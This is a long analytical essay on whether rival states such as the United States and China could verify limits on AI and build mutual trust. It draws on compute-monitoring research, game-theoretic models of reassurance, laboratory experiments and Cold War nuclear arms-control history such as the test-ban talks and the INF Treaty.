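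Power readings are much worse at showing how much computing took place, because some operations use far less energy than others. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers measured this on Nvidia A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format. With the tightest additional restrictions, including letting the verifier re-run the declared work, the figure fell to about 6 per cent. The lower figure therefore depends on the operator revealing much more than its electricity use.

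### Why a weapon's software is harder to check

All of these methods rely on the size of a large training run. Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that use thousands of chips for several months. Such a project needs a building, a power supply, cooling equipment and a large staff, all of which inspectors can look for. They think states could verify various rules this way, including military limits, but only where the military work uses computing on that scale.

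A finished targeting system may run on a few chips inside a vehicle or command post. The step where an officer approves its recommendation may be a few lines of code around the model, and removing those lines might hardly change a sensor's reading.

Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors can find the large, slow plants that make the material, but a state could assemble a weapon quickly and on a small scale at many military bases. A limit on large training runs resembles the ban on producing material, and a limit on weapon software resembles the ban on assembling bombs. Coe and Vaynman also expect states to find it easier to limit warships than cyber weapons of similar importance, because a warship is large and nobody would mistake it for a civilian ship.

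A promise of human control is even harder to verify because it concerns what a state will do in a crisis. A government could keep officers in charge through ten years of inspections, then switch to automatic launch on the first day of a war. Its rival might detect the change only after the missiles had been launched. In that case *q* would be close to zero, however good the inspections had been.

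### The trust that remains

Even for large training runs, a government would have to rely on people and equipment it does not fully control, including network taps, sensors and chips. China and the United States would each worry that security features designed in the other country contained a back door. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the most severe problems of building verification into chips. External sensors reduce this problem, but Kimpson's results assume that the inspectors own the probe and that the operator cannot touch it.

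The state that sends inspectors relies on their skill and honesty, while the state that receives them may suspect them of spying. Coe and Vaynman point out that spies among the inspectors could recruit informants, help organise a coup or choose targets for a later attack. Evidence from intelligence agencies avoids some of these problems, but other countries find it hard to confirm.

Undeclared sites are probably the largest technical gap in verification. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, equivalent to roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because centres of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size has cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure rests on a single study of public images,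 and intelligence agencies can probably do better. It also assumes that nobody is hiding the site. If a state tries to hide its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten think that other states cannot rule out hidden facilities with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Much smaller sites could still matter. Scher cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He considers activity on that scale effectively undetectable. Testing whether new ideas work in large models takes more computing power, so a secret programme would become easier to find as it advanced.

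A government's trust in its rival affects how it reads a clean inspection report. Suppose inspectors have an 80 per cent chance of finding a hidden site if one exists, and they find nothing. A government that put the chance of a hidden site at 10 per cent before the inspection should now put it at about 2 per cent. A government that started at 50 per cent should still put it at about 17 per cent. The first might sign an agreement and the second might refuse, even though both believe the same report.

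Finally, a government must rely on the response to a violation. Koopmanschap and Barten stop at detection and acknowledge that they leave the response open. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would respond first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Sanctions usually take a long time to hurt. If a state could gain a decisive lead in a few months, its rival would need a faster response. The rival would also have to believe that its own leaders and allies would use that response based on ambiguous sensor data.

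Much of the reliance that verification requires is easier to establish than trust in a rival's aims. Engineers from both countries can take a sensor apart, test it and build a backup, but they cannot examine a rival's intentions in any comparable way. Good verification could replace much of the trust that rivals find hardest to establish, though it would not make trust unnecessary.

### The transparency-security trade-off

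States accept little verification, which is puzzling if it can do so much. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to the transparency-security trade-off. They argue that arms control fails when any inspection good enough to reassure one state would reveal too much about the other.

In their model, a state that secretly arms succeeds in each period with probability λ, and everyone can see the new weapon once it exists. If the attempt fails, monitors detect it with probability τ. The cheating state therefore loses its reward for compliance with probability λ + τ(1 − λ). The agreement deters cheating only if this expected loss is at least as large as the expected benefit of the new weapon minus the cost of trying to build it. This sets a minimum level of monitoring, which is higher when a state can arm more quickly or the weapon would change the balance of power more.

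There is also a maximum level of openness, beyond which the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. The inspected state foresees this and refuses. A deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and Coe and Vaynman show that the two states could always find a deal.

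Coe and Vaynman's clearest historical example is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Iraq feared the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never convinced other governments that the programmes had ended for good, which contributed to the 2003 war. But Iraq also planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended, so it may have obstructed inspections to protect that option as well as the regime.

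The trade-off also helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them to be sure Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreements of the period limited the building of large warships, which governments could verify through espionage without admitting inspectors. These cases show that officials took the problem seriously, but they are weaker evidence that it was decisive, because a government that dislikes an agreement for other reasons can also say it has secrets to protect.

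For AI, the trade-off is probably most severe when inspectors need access to a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. Unlike a missile, a model can be copied during an inspection, and anyone with a copy of the weights has the model itself. If an agreement banned models that can plan a cyberattack on a power grid, inspectors would have to run a model to test for this ability. If the weights leaked during the test, the inspecting state would acquire the capability it wanted to ban.

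A rival inspecting a targeting system could gain a great deal without copying anything. It might learn which kinds of camouflage work against the system, or how much evidence the system needs before it recommends a strike. The owner could make this knowledge useless by retraining the system after each inspection, but the inspectors would then have checked a version that was no longer in use.

Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off to be worse when the weapon being limited is kept close to other secrets. A commercial data centre holds valuable business information but usually no war plans, whereas a command post holds many. A limit on civilian training runs is therefore more likely to succeed than a limit on targeting software, which is harder to observe and is kept near more information that the host wants to hide.

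### Checks that reveal less

Supporters of verification reply that the trade-off depends on the method. Coe and Vaynman's own account of the Cold War supports this, since the superpowers agreed to inspections of intermediate-range missiles after they came to see the trade-off as mild. If a new method could confirm compliance while revealing almost nothing else, states would find more agreements acceptable.

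One such method uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides the data from both. Inspectors could test a model there without seeing its weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls these environments fast but notes that users must trust the company that made the hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips are secure enough to resist a well-funded state.

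Zero-knowledge proofs are mathematical proofs that a computation followed certain rules. Anyone can check them without trusting the hardware or seeing the secret data the computation used. Their main drawback is that they take a lot of computation to produce. They also cover only the computations the operator chooses to prove, so a state could prove that one job was innocent while running a forbidden job on other machines. Inspectors would still need sensors or chip counts to look for undeclared work.

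Automated inspectors are another possibility. Scher suggests that an AI system could read a company's code and report only apparent violations, so that no foreign inspector would see the code. Both sides would have to trust the AI system to do the job well and resist manipulation. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a method for recording the data that enters and leaves a cluster. The method is meant to reduce some of this dependence because it does not need a processor both sides trust, but the two sides would still have to analyse the raw evidence it provides.

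Even a power sensor can reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers recovered the structure and weights of AI models from chips' physical signals. In their own experiment, the software performed almost as well when they reduced the sampling rate by a factor of 256. So states could perhaps agree on sensors too coarse for stealing a model but good enough for detecting training, much as the Open Skies Treaty limited the resolution of cameras. Someone would first have to test how much a determined spy could learn from the coarser readings.

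These methods are less promising for weapons. A proof might show that a targeting program contains a step requiring an officer to approve the strike, without revealing how the program chooses targets. It would not show that the missile battery runs that program, or that the officer has time to think. Connecting the proof to the real weapon would probably require letting inspectors or their equipment onto the base.

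Rivals would also have to cooperate before most of these tools existed. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Chinese and Western researchers, discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods that both trust. They acknowledge that the methods vary in maturity and need further research and testing. The draft treaty on superintelligence would also begin with confidence-building and transparency measures and add full verification later, so the two governments would have to rely on much weaker checks at first.

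## Whether deeply distrustful rivals can start to build trust

Kydd holds that two governments that expect the worst of each other can always start to build trust through a first agreement of the right size, even if they have only weak means of verification at first. Offensive realists doubt that governments can find such an agreement.

### The offensive realists' objection

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 2001 that states can never be certain of each other's intentions, so great powers live in fear and try to gain as much power as they can. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (2024) that he considers this a tragedy because competition can force conflict even on states that would prefer peace.

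Offensive realists think signals cannot build trust between deeply distrustful rivals. A greedy state will also make any gesture that is safe to make, hoping to exploit its rival later when more is at stake. A gesture dangerous enough to put off a greedy state is probably too dangerous for a frightened peaceful one. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) notes that the actions that would demonstrate a state's peaceful motives often make it more vulnerable to attack.

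*The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (Rosato, 2014) argues that neither a state's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Rosato's policy brief for International Security, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, summarises the reasons. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force against a major rival, and they can lie about them. Ideology is a poor guide because Germany, which Rosato counts as a liberal power, fought four other liberal powers in the First World War. Great powers rarely make deep arms cuts, and they cannot prove their good faith by buying defensive weapons because states have never managed to tell these apart from offensive ones. Joining a security institution reveals little because the major ones have not allowed members to be punished for breaking the rules.

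Rosato's most difficult point for Kydd is that even if a government somehow learned its rival's present plans, a new leader or a new technology could change them. Kydd's game leaves this out, because each state remains the same type in both rounds. A promise about military AI would probably have to survive changes in both leadership and technology.

However, Rosato asks for more certainty than an agreement requires. In Kydd's one-round game, a peaceful state will cooperate if it thinks its rival is as likely to be peaceful as greedy, and good inspections lower that threshold. Evidence that raised a government's estimate of the probability that its rival is peaceful from 0.2 to 0.5 would leave it very unsure, but could still be enough for it to cooperate. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article in *Correspondence*. In his later book, *Intentions in great power politics*,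 Rosato (2021) accepts that states that trust each other can live at peace, so he and Kydd disagree mainly about whether rivals can get the information they need.

### Kydd's game in the laboratory

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's game on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in an economics laboratory at Purdue University. In each of 18 sessions, participants played the two-round game 24 to 43 times with randomly chosen partners.

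Before each game, the players learned their own type and the probability that their partner was security-seeking. This probability, their prior trust, was one-third, one-half or two-thirds. The first round was worth 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2 times as much as the second. In the second round, a security-seeking player earned a dollar if both cooperated, 67 cents for cheating a cooperative partner, 33 cents if both cheated and nothing if only the partner cheated. A greedy player earned 67 cents if both cooperated and a dollar for cheating a cooperative partner, with the other amounts unchanged. Between the rounds, each player saw what the partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and said how confident they were.

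The three levels of trust and six levels of stakes made 18 conditions. Kydd's model predicts that security-seeking players will cooperate in the first round in 17 of them, and that pairs of such players will always cooperate in the second round in 14. Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, partly because players in preliminary trials with trust of one-third had cooperated far less than the model predicted.

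Signals worked in the direction Kydd expected. Two security-seeking players were least likely to cooperate in the second round when the first-round stakes were 0.2 or 2, and more likely at stakes in between. As the stakes rose from 0.2 to 0.4, greedy players became much less willing to cooperate in the first round, while security-seeking players remained about as willing until the stakes passed 0.6. Security-seeking players made up less than 60 per cent of those who cooperated at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. The players seemed to understand this, because a partner's cooperation raised their trust more when the stakes were higher.

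But the players cooperated much less than the model predicted. Across all levels of trust, pairs of security-seeking players did best when the first-round stakes were 0.6, but only just over 40 per cent of them cooperated in the second round. When trust was two-thirds, the best rate was 54 per cent. When trust was one-third, these pairs failed to cooperate 60 to 80 per cent of the time at stakes between 0.4 and 1, although the model predicts complete success at some of these stakes. Low trust made reassurance considerably harder, although Kydd's result is supposed to hold at any level of trust.

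Some of this caution cost the players money. With trust of two-thirds and stakes of 0.6, security-seeking players earned an average of 91 cents if they cooperated in the first round and 65 cents if they cheated. In conditions where they should have cooperated, given how others actually behaved, security-seeking players cheated 43 per cent of the time. Those who cheated also learned less from what they saw. A partner's cooperation raised their trust by an average of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for those who had cooperated. The cheaters guessed their partner's type correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for the cooperators.

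Yoder and Haynes conclude that offensive realism is incoherent as a theory of rational states but may describe how some people behave. A few people who behave that way can make caution sensible for everyone else. In the one-round game, trust of 0.5 is enough if every security-seeking player cooperates. If only six in ten do, a player needs trust of at least 0.83.

### From students to governments

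The finding that signals work best at intermediate stakes is more likely to apply to governments than the finding that cooperation was low. Yoder and Haynes reason that if officials are more rational or experienced than students, they should follow the model more closely. By the same argument, officials might also cooperate more often, which makes the students' low rates of cooperation less informative. On the other hand, many participants were economics students, who probably understood the incentives better than most people.

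The laboratory was also an easier setting than diplomacy. Players knew the exact probability that their partner was greedy and saw the partner's move without error, and a mistake cost them less than a dollar. No government knows its rival's payoffs that well. The lowest level of trust in the experiment was one-third, but two deeply suspicious governments might give each other only a one-in-five chance of being trustworthy. At one in five, Kydd's model allows only a narrow range of stakes, and the experiment suggests that many peaceful governments would not take the risk even if negotiators found stakes within that range.

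Governments may also look at the wrong evidence. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) used 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how leaders and intelligence services judged their adversaries in three cases. Leaders often relied on their own theories and on vivid, personal information, and sometimes ignored costly signals. Intelligence services concentrated on the adversary's weapons. A signal that should be convincing according to game theory could therefore fail to convince a leader.

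### Reforms at home as a first step

*The Domestic Sources of International Trust* (2026), by Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, argues that domestic policy may offer rivals a safer way to begin building trust. Penn State summarises the article in *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*.

In their baseline model, two states play a trust game twice with equal stakes. If trust is too low, neither cooperates in the first round. A peaceful state expects its rival to cheat, because the rival is probably greedy and even a peaceful rival may cheat out of distrust. In Kydd's game, with the payoffs used earlier, trust would have to be at least 1/4 for two equal rounds to work. When trust is low, Kydd's smaller first round has to be almost exactly the right size. McManus and her coauthors add that a rival may not notice a few dismantled missiles or know how to interpret them.

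The payoff from disarming depends heavily on what a state's rival does next, whereas a state that frees political prisoners gets most of the benefits and drawbacks whatever its rival does. McManus and her coauthors call this "independence". Suppose that, for a peaceful state, mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual cheating 0, being cheated while cooperating −0.9, and cheating a cooperative partner −0.1. Let *b* be the share of the payoff that does not depend on the rival. If the state is certain that its rival will cheat, it gets *b* − 0.9(1 − *b*) by cooperating and −0.1*b* by refusing. Cooperating is therefore better whenever *b* is above 0.45, even with no trust.

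A state in this position can also take a very large first step, since it does not need to limit what its rival could gain by cheating. A greedy state can no longer excuse its refusal by claiming it feared being cheated.

The act must still reveal something about foreign policy, and most domestic choices do not. A new speed limit may be independent of what a rival does, but it is no evidence of whether the government would keep a treaty. McManus and her coauthors find that a moderate correlation between domestic and foreign aims is enough to build some trust, though the act reveals more when the correlation is stronger.

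### Gorbachev's reforms

When Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, President Reagan already thought the Soviet Union had exploited earlier arms agreements, so an offer of arms control was unlikely to reassure him. McManus and her coauthors argue that Soviet reforms at home began to change American opinion before the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987.

In 1986 Gorbachev released the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov from internal exile. George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, recalled that this impressed some of Gorbachev's strongest sceptics. The Soviet government issued about 1,000 exit visas to Soviet Jews in 1986 and 80,000 in 1988. It also legalised some private business and allowed much freer public debate. Gorbachev expected this openness to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and these benefits did not depend much on Washington.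 When Margaret Thatcher met him in late 1987, journalists noticed that she gave his reforms almost as much weight as the superpower talks, and that she saw them as a sign that arms negotiations could progress too.

The timing supports the theory less clearly than its authors suggest. The CIA's senior Soviet analyst thought that sceptics could still dismiss the reforms until the second half of 1988, when a party conference and the removal of several conservatives made a return to the old system much less likely. By then the two governments had signed the missile treaty. Gorbachev also made important concessions in the missile talks, so the effect of his domestic policies is hard to separate from that of his foreign policy. The reforms probably made Western leaders more willing to negotiate, but the case does not show that they could have created enough trust alone.

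### Trust through repression

South Korea is a more surprising case. In May 1961, army officers led by Park Chung-hee overthrew an elected government. Park once had ties to Communists, and an American intelligence estimate could not rule out that he was a long-term Communist agent. Washington disavowed the coup and waited before supporting the new government.

Park moved first by suppressing Communists and imposing economic reforms, both of which his government wanted for its own reasons. By October the American ambassador was reporting that the regime "offers much hope", despite its authoritarian character. The Kennedy administration received Park at the White House later that year, and South Korea went on to send soldiers to support the American war in Vietnam. Park's actions were enough to start cooperation, even though the United States had given nothing in return. In McManus and her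 coauthors' model, this sequence requires the first state to have a fairly independent policy to offer and to already trust the other at least moderately. Park met the second condition because he was confident that Washington would support an anti-Communist government.

Park replaced an elected government and repressed his opponents, yet his repression raised American trust because American officials saw it as evidence that he would side with them against Communism. This is difficult for a simple value-based account, in which democracies trust other states for being liberal. Soviet liberalisation also raised trust in the 1980s. Whether a liberal or illiberal act builds trust depends on what the other government thinks it reveals about its partner's aims.

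A defender of the value-based view could reasonably reply that anti-Communism was itself a shared value, but this changes the theory considerably. Shared values would then include anything two governments agree on, including a common enemy, and an observer could no longer predict trust from type of government.

Park's South Korea is also an imperfect model for rivals, because it needed American support and Washington wanted to know which side South Korea was on. China and the United States are not deciding whether to join the same alliance. McManus and her coauthors chose both of their cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases do not show how often domestic reforms fail to reassure anyone.

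### When mistrust corrects itself

A good first step may still fail if the other side misreads it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems. Mistrust is a state's uncertainty about its rival's aims or capabilities. Misperception is seeing the rival's action wrongly. Misunderstanding is not knowing how the rival has seen the state's own actions or how much the rival now trusts it.

In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, two states take turns to act first. A peaceful act sometimes looks hostile, but a hostile act never looks peaceful, and each state considers only the current round. If two peaceful states start with enough trust and both can see when one of them has misread an act, they eventually reach lasting peace. A state whose peaceful gesture was misread knows why its rival turned hostile, so it keeps trying until the rival reads a gesture correctly.

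The result is very different if misreadings are private. Suppose the game has Kydd's payoffs, each peaceful state's trust in the other is 0.8, and a peaceful act looks hostile one time in twenty.

1. The first state acts peacefully, but the second sees a hostile act. The second state's trust falls from 0.8 to about 0.17.
2. The second state acts first in the next round and is hostile.
3. The first state does not know whether the second misread its gesture, whether it has itself misread the second state's act, or whether the second state is greedy. Its trust falls to about 0.28.
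4. A state needs trust of about 0.35 to make a peaceful opening move in this game, so the first state now becomes hostile too.

From then on, both states are hostile in every round. Neither learns anything new from the other's actions, because a peaceful state in this position behaves exactly like a greedy one. A single mistake has made two peaceful states permanently hostile, even though they had trusted each other a great deal.

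In a third version, states remember only the latest act, so they know that they are in conflict but not how it began. After enough rounds, it becomes plausible that the conflict began with a mistake, and a peaceful state tries cooperating again. Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare this pattern to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeated civil wars from 1851 and agreed to share power in 1957. With the numbers above, a peaceful state tries again every third round. If only one peaceful act in a hundred looks hostile, mistakes start fewer conflicts, but each conflict lasts longer. A hostile act is then much more likely to be deliberate, so a peaceful state tries again only every fourteenth round.

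Kydd predicted that tragic conflicts between peaceful states would make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improved. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that this prediction can fail in a long relationship with limited memory, so their result is closer to Mearsheimer's pessimism.

These results are discouraging for rivals that start with very low trust. In all three versions, if trust is below the level a state needs to make the first peaceful move, both states are hostile from the beginning. Mistrust corrects itself only if the states first have enough trust to act. But the models are probably too pessimistic about opening moves, because they leave out the future benefits of reassurance, which are the reason Kydd's states take a risk. Acemoglu and Wolitzky acknowledge that researchers know little about how often real misperceptions occur.

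The difference between public and private mistakes strengthens the case for an incident channel. If a government tells its rival that it took a software update or a drone flight as hostile, the rival at least learns that its action was misread. However, a greedy state could use such a complaint as a pretext.

### Which AI policies could reassure a rival

McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reforms might one day help the United States and China build trust, but applying their theory to AI policy requires inference. A useful policy would have to be visible to the other government, worth adopting whatever that government did, and unappealing to a state that planned to exploit its rival.

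CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, offers some candidates. CSET groups costly signals into four kinds:

- public commitments, such as a promise to test AI models;
- costs paid at the start, such as licensing rules or large testing facilities;
- costs paid over time, such as accounting for the use of chips in data centres;
- costs that the sender can later recover, such as investment in models whose workings are easier to interpret.

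Many of these measures would reveal little about a state's aims. A greedy state might also build an expensive testing facility, because it too wants weapons that work. A government might introduce licensing because it takes accidents seriously, or to gain more control over companies whose models it wants for its armed forces. Chip accounting seems more promising because it would make later inspections easier, which a state planning a secret training run would not want. But it would reassure a rival only if the rival could check the accounts.

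A unilateral limit on training large models would probably be a stronger signal, but it would fail the test of independence, because a state that stopped training could fall behind if its rival continued. A domestic law requiring human approval for nuclear launches protects the state that adopts it from its own software, whatever its rival does. That also makes it a weak signal, because a greedy state might adopt it for the same protection.

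Openness about military AI may be the best compromise. A government could publish reports on accidents, let independent auditors examine targeting systems and protect officers who overrule those systems. These steps would make its own weapons safer, while a government preparing a surprise attack would have more to lose from the scrutiny. A rival could still search the reports for weaknesses, which would limit how much the government could publish. A country that already allowed such scrutiny would also build little trust by announcing it again, just as a market economy could not have reassured anyone by copying Gorbachev's economic reforms.

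The rival would also have to notice the audit rule. Yarhi-Milo's findings suggest that leaders respond to vivid events and that intelligence services count weapons, so both could overlook such a rule. A foreign government might be more likely to notice the public trial of a commander who had let software select targets without review than the law used to try the commander.

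## Whether trust came before or after inspection in nuclear arms control

The United States has argued about nuclear inspections with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, since the 1950s. This history is the longest-running evidence on whether rivals must trust each other before they admit inspectors, or whether trust can come after inspections.

A government usually demands an inspection because it doubts its rival's promise, but the government admitting the inspectors may need some trust in its rival, even if the rival doesn't trust it.

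### The test-ban talks of 1958–63

After fallout from American and Soviet hydrogen bombs caused alarm in the 1950s, the nuclear powers began to discuss a ban on testing. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told President Eisenhower that a ban needed no inspectors, because other countries would detect any explosion. Eisenhower replied that they could be sure of detecting only the largest ones. The State Department's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, an official history of the talks, calls verification the most persistent obstacle to a treaty.

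In the summer of 1958, experts from eight countries met in Geneva and designed a monitoring system with 170 to 180 control posts on land, ten on ships, and regular flights. They recognised that inspectors would still have to visit some sites, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. American underground tests then showed that telling the two apart was harder than the experts had thought.

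The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 without any agreed way to check that the others had stopped. The pause lasted almost three years. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so two days later. The United States followed within two weeks. Governments can evidently observe a limit without inspections while it suits them, but they may give their rivals very little warning before abandoning it.

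By then the negotiators were arguing mainly about how many inspections a year to allow on Soviet territory. The positions below come from TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*, the State Department, a letter from President Kennedy and a newspaper report, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*.

| Date | Inspections a year the West wanted | Inspections a year Moscow offered |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
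| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | 0 |
| December 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | About 4 (reportedly 30 over seven years) | 2 or 3, with a hint of withdrawing them |
| July 1963 | 0, for a ban that left out underground tests | 0 |

The difference between three and seven inspections could matter a good deal. Suppose that instruments record 50 suspicious tremors a year in the Soviet Union and that inspectors choose among them at random. If ten of the tremors are secret tests, three inspections have about a 50 per cent chance of finding at least one, and seven have about an 81 per cent chance. In the version of Kydd's game with inspections, a peaceful state that could respond in time would then need trust of about 0.33 with three inspections and 0.16 with seven. If there is only one secret test, however, the chances fall to 6 and 14 per cent, so even seven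 inspections, which might expose a testing programme, would probably miss a single test.

Politics also affected the number of inspections each side would accept. Washington cut its demand from 20 to seven in under three years, partly because detection had improved, and members of the Kennedy administration disagreed about how many they needed, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The Soviet Union objected that inspections would be used for espionage. An American U-2 spy plane had been shot down over the Soviet Union in May 1960, and in November 1961 Moscow complained that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies".

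The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 seems to have made both leaders keener on a deal. That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy and accepted a few inspections. He thought an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had said that the United States might settle for two to four. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, replied that the only number Dean had mentioned was eight to ten. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against inspectors spying on the way to a site, and admitted that he did not fully understand why inspections caused the Soviet Union such difficulty. Khrushchev answered that inspections were unnecessary and that his offer of two or three was purely a concession.

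In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even that offer. The American and British envoys said they would settle for a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect violations with its own equipment. The three governments reached agreement in ten days. Underground testing stayed legal, and a ban on it was the only part that had needed inspectors.

The treaty is good evidence that states can limit weapons with little trust if they choose limits they can check from outside. But the ability to detect violations does not explain why the Soviet Union agreed when it did. It had rejected a similar Anglo-American proposal only a year earlier, and monitoring equipment can hardly have changed enough in that time to account for the reversal. According to the U.S. State Department, the American envoy, Averell Harriman, suspected that Khrushchev wanted the treaty in order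 to isolate China, which was challenging Soviet leadership of the Communist world. If Harriman was right, monitoring made the treaty possible, but the Soviet Union agreed to it because its interests had changed.

### SALT I and the limits of satellites

The two SALT I agreements of 1972 worked similarly. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two defensive sites with 100 interceptors each, and an interim agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. According to Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the two countries checked such agreements with satellites, and presumably spies, without inspecting each other's bases.

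Each government did have to leave the other's satellites alone, which the agreements required, but the other would probably have noticed any interference.

When negotiators relied on satellites for verification, they could limit only what a satellite could see. A missile silo is visible from space, but the number of warheads inside a missile is not, so a country could keep within its limit on launchers and still put more warheads on each missile. The later START I treaty of 1991 assigned a fixed number of warheads to each missile, so that counting launchers gave a maximum number of warheads, but getting an actual count required inspectors.

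### The INF Treaty and inspectors on Soviet soil

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Gorbachev signed on 8 December 1987, banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. It was the first treaty to let American inspectors onto Soviet soil, and Soviet inspectors into the United States, as the Carnegie Endowment (2007) notes. By May 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles. Figures from the US government's office of International Information Programs show how unequal the cuts were:

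| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles eliminated | 846 | 1,846 |
| Launchers eliminated | 289 | 825 |
| Best-known types | 234 Pershing II, 443 cruise missiles | 654 SS-20 |

In *The INF Treaty*, Roland Lajoie describes leading the American team that watched the first Soviet missile being destroyed, at Kapustin Yar in 1988. The Soviets had opened both ends of the missile's canister so the inspectors could measure it and confirm it was an SS-20. An official history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists records that American inspectors observed every Soviet elimination. Each country also had up to 30 inspectors living outside a factory gate in the other, the Americans at Votkinsk in Russia and the Soviets at Magna in Utah, to check vehicles leaving the factory.

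The Soviet government, which had earlier refused seven visits a year to suspected test sites, had now accepted foreign inspectors living beside a missile plant. The Foreign Service Journal (2020) attributes this change to national interests. American Pershing II missiles in Europe could hit command posts in Moscow without warning, so Soviet leaders badly wanted them removed, and the United States insisted on inspections as part of the deal.

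Wheeler, Baker and Considine (2016), in *Trust or verification?*, argue instead that accepting verification was itself an act of trust. A state that admits inspectors makes itself vulnerable, and they think Gorbachev accepted that vulnerability after coming to see the United States as more trustworthy. On this account, trust came before inspection, at least on the Soviet side. Reagan's government needed less trust, which fits his fondness for the Russian proverb "trust, but verify".

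The Pershing threat explains why Moscow wanted the American missiles gone better than it explains why Moscow accepted inspectors. Washington had also insisted on inspections in 1963, and Khrushchev gave up a complete test ban to avoid them. But removing a direct threat to Moscow was probably worth more to Soviet leaders than ending underground tests, so they might have accepted the same risk for a bigger reward without trusting Washington any more than before. They were also scrapping their own missiles, so much of what inspectors learned about them would soon be useless.

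Votkinsk is harder to explain that way. The factory also assembled long-range missiles that the Soviet Union meant to keep, and a government that still saw every inspector as a NATO spy would have had good reason to refuse a permanent post at the factory gate. Gorbachev's changed view of the United States, which accompanied the domestic reforms, therefore probably contributed. Thinking the Americans unlikely to attack may have been enough, even if he had little confidence in their promises generally.

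Some officials thought the inspections then produced more trust. The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency credited "growing trust" with enabling the two countries to secure and dismantle weapons of mass destruction together, according to The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*. But the agency carries out inspections, so it would be expected to speak well of them. A larger problem is that the Cold War ended during the first three years of inspections. Eastern Europe's Communist governments fell and the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, and either event could have raised American trust even without inspections.

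Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of developing a banned missile and withdrew in 2019, so any trust the inspections had built was not enough to preserve the treaty.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 American and Soviet scientists took on the narrower problem of whether each side could believe the other's measurements. A 1974 treaty had limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, largely because officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb and measure the size of the explosion by how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. Soviet scientists preferred seismic readings, which did not require foreigners near the test shaft.

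The two governments agreed to try the methods on one explosion in each country. Soviet scientists took measurements in Nevada on 17 August, and American scientists did the same at Semipalatinsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, on 14 September. In 1990 the governments signed new verification rules for the 1974 treaty, which came into force that December.

Scientists had tried to settle a similar question in 1962. At a Pugwash conference, one of a series of unofficial meetings on nuclear dangers, some Soviet and American participants endorsed unmanned seismic stations, or "black boxes", as a substitute for many inspections. Kennedy gave their agreement little weight. He told Khrushchev that none of the Americans represented the government and none was a seismologist. The scientists in 1988, by contrast, had official backing and could measure a real explosion.

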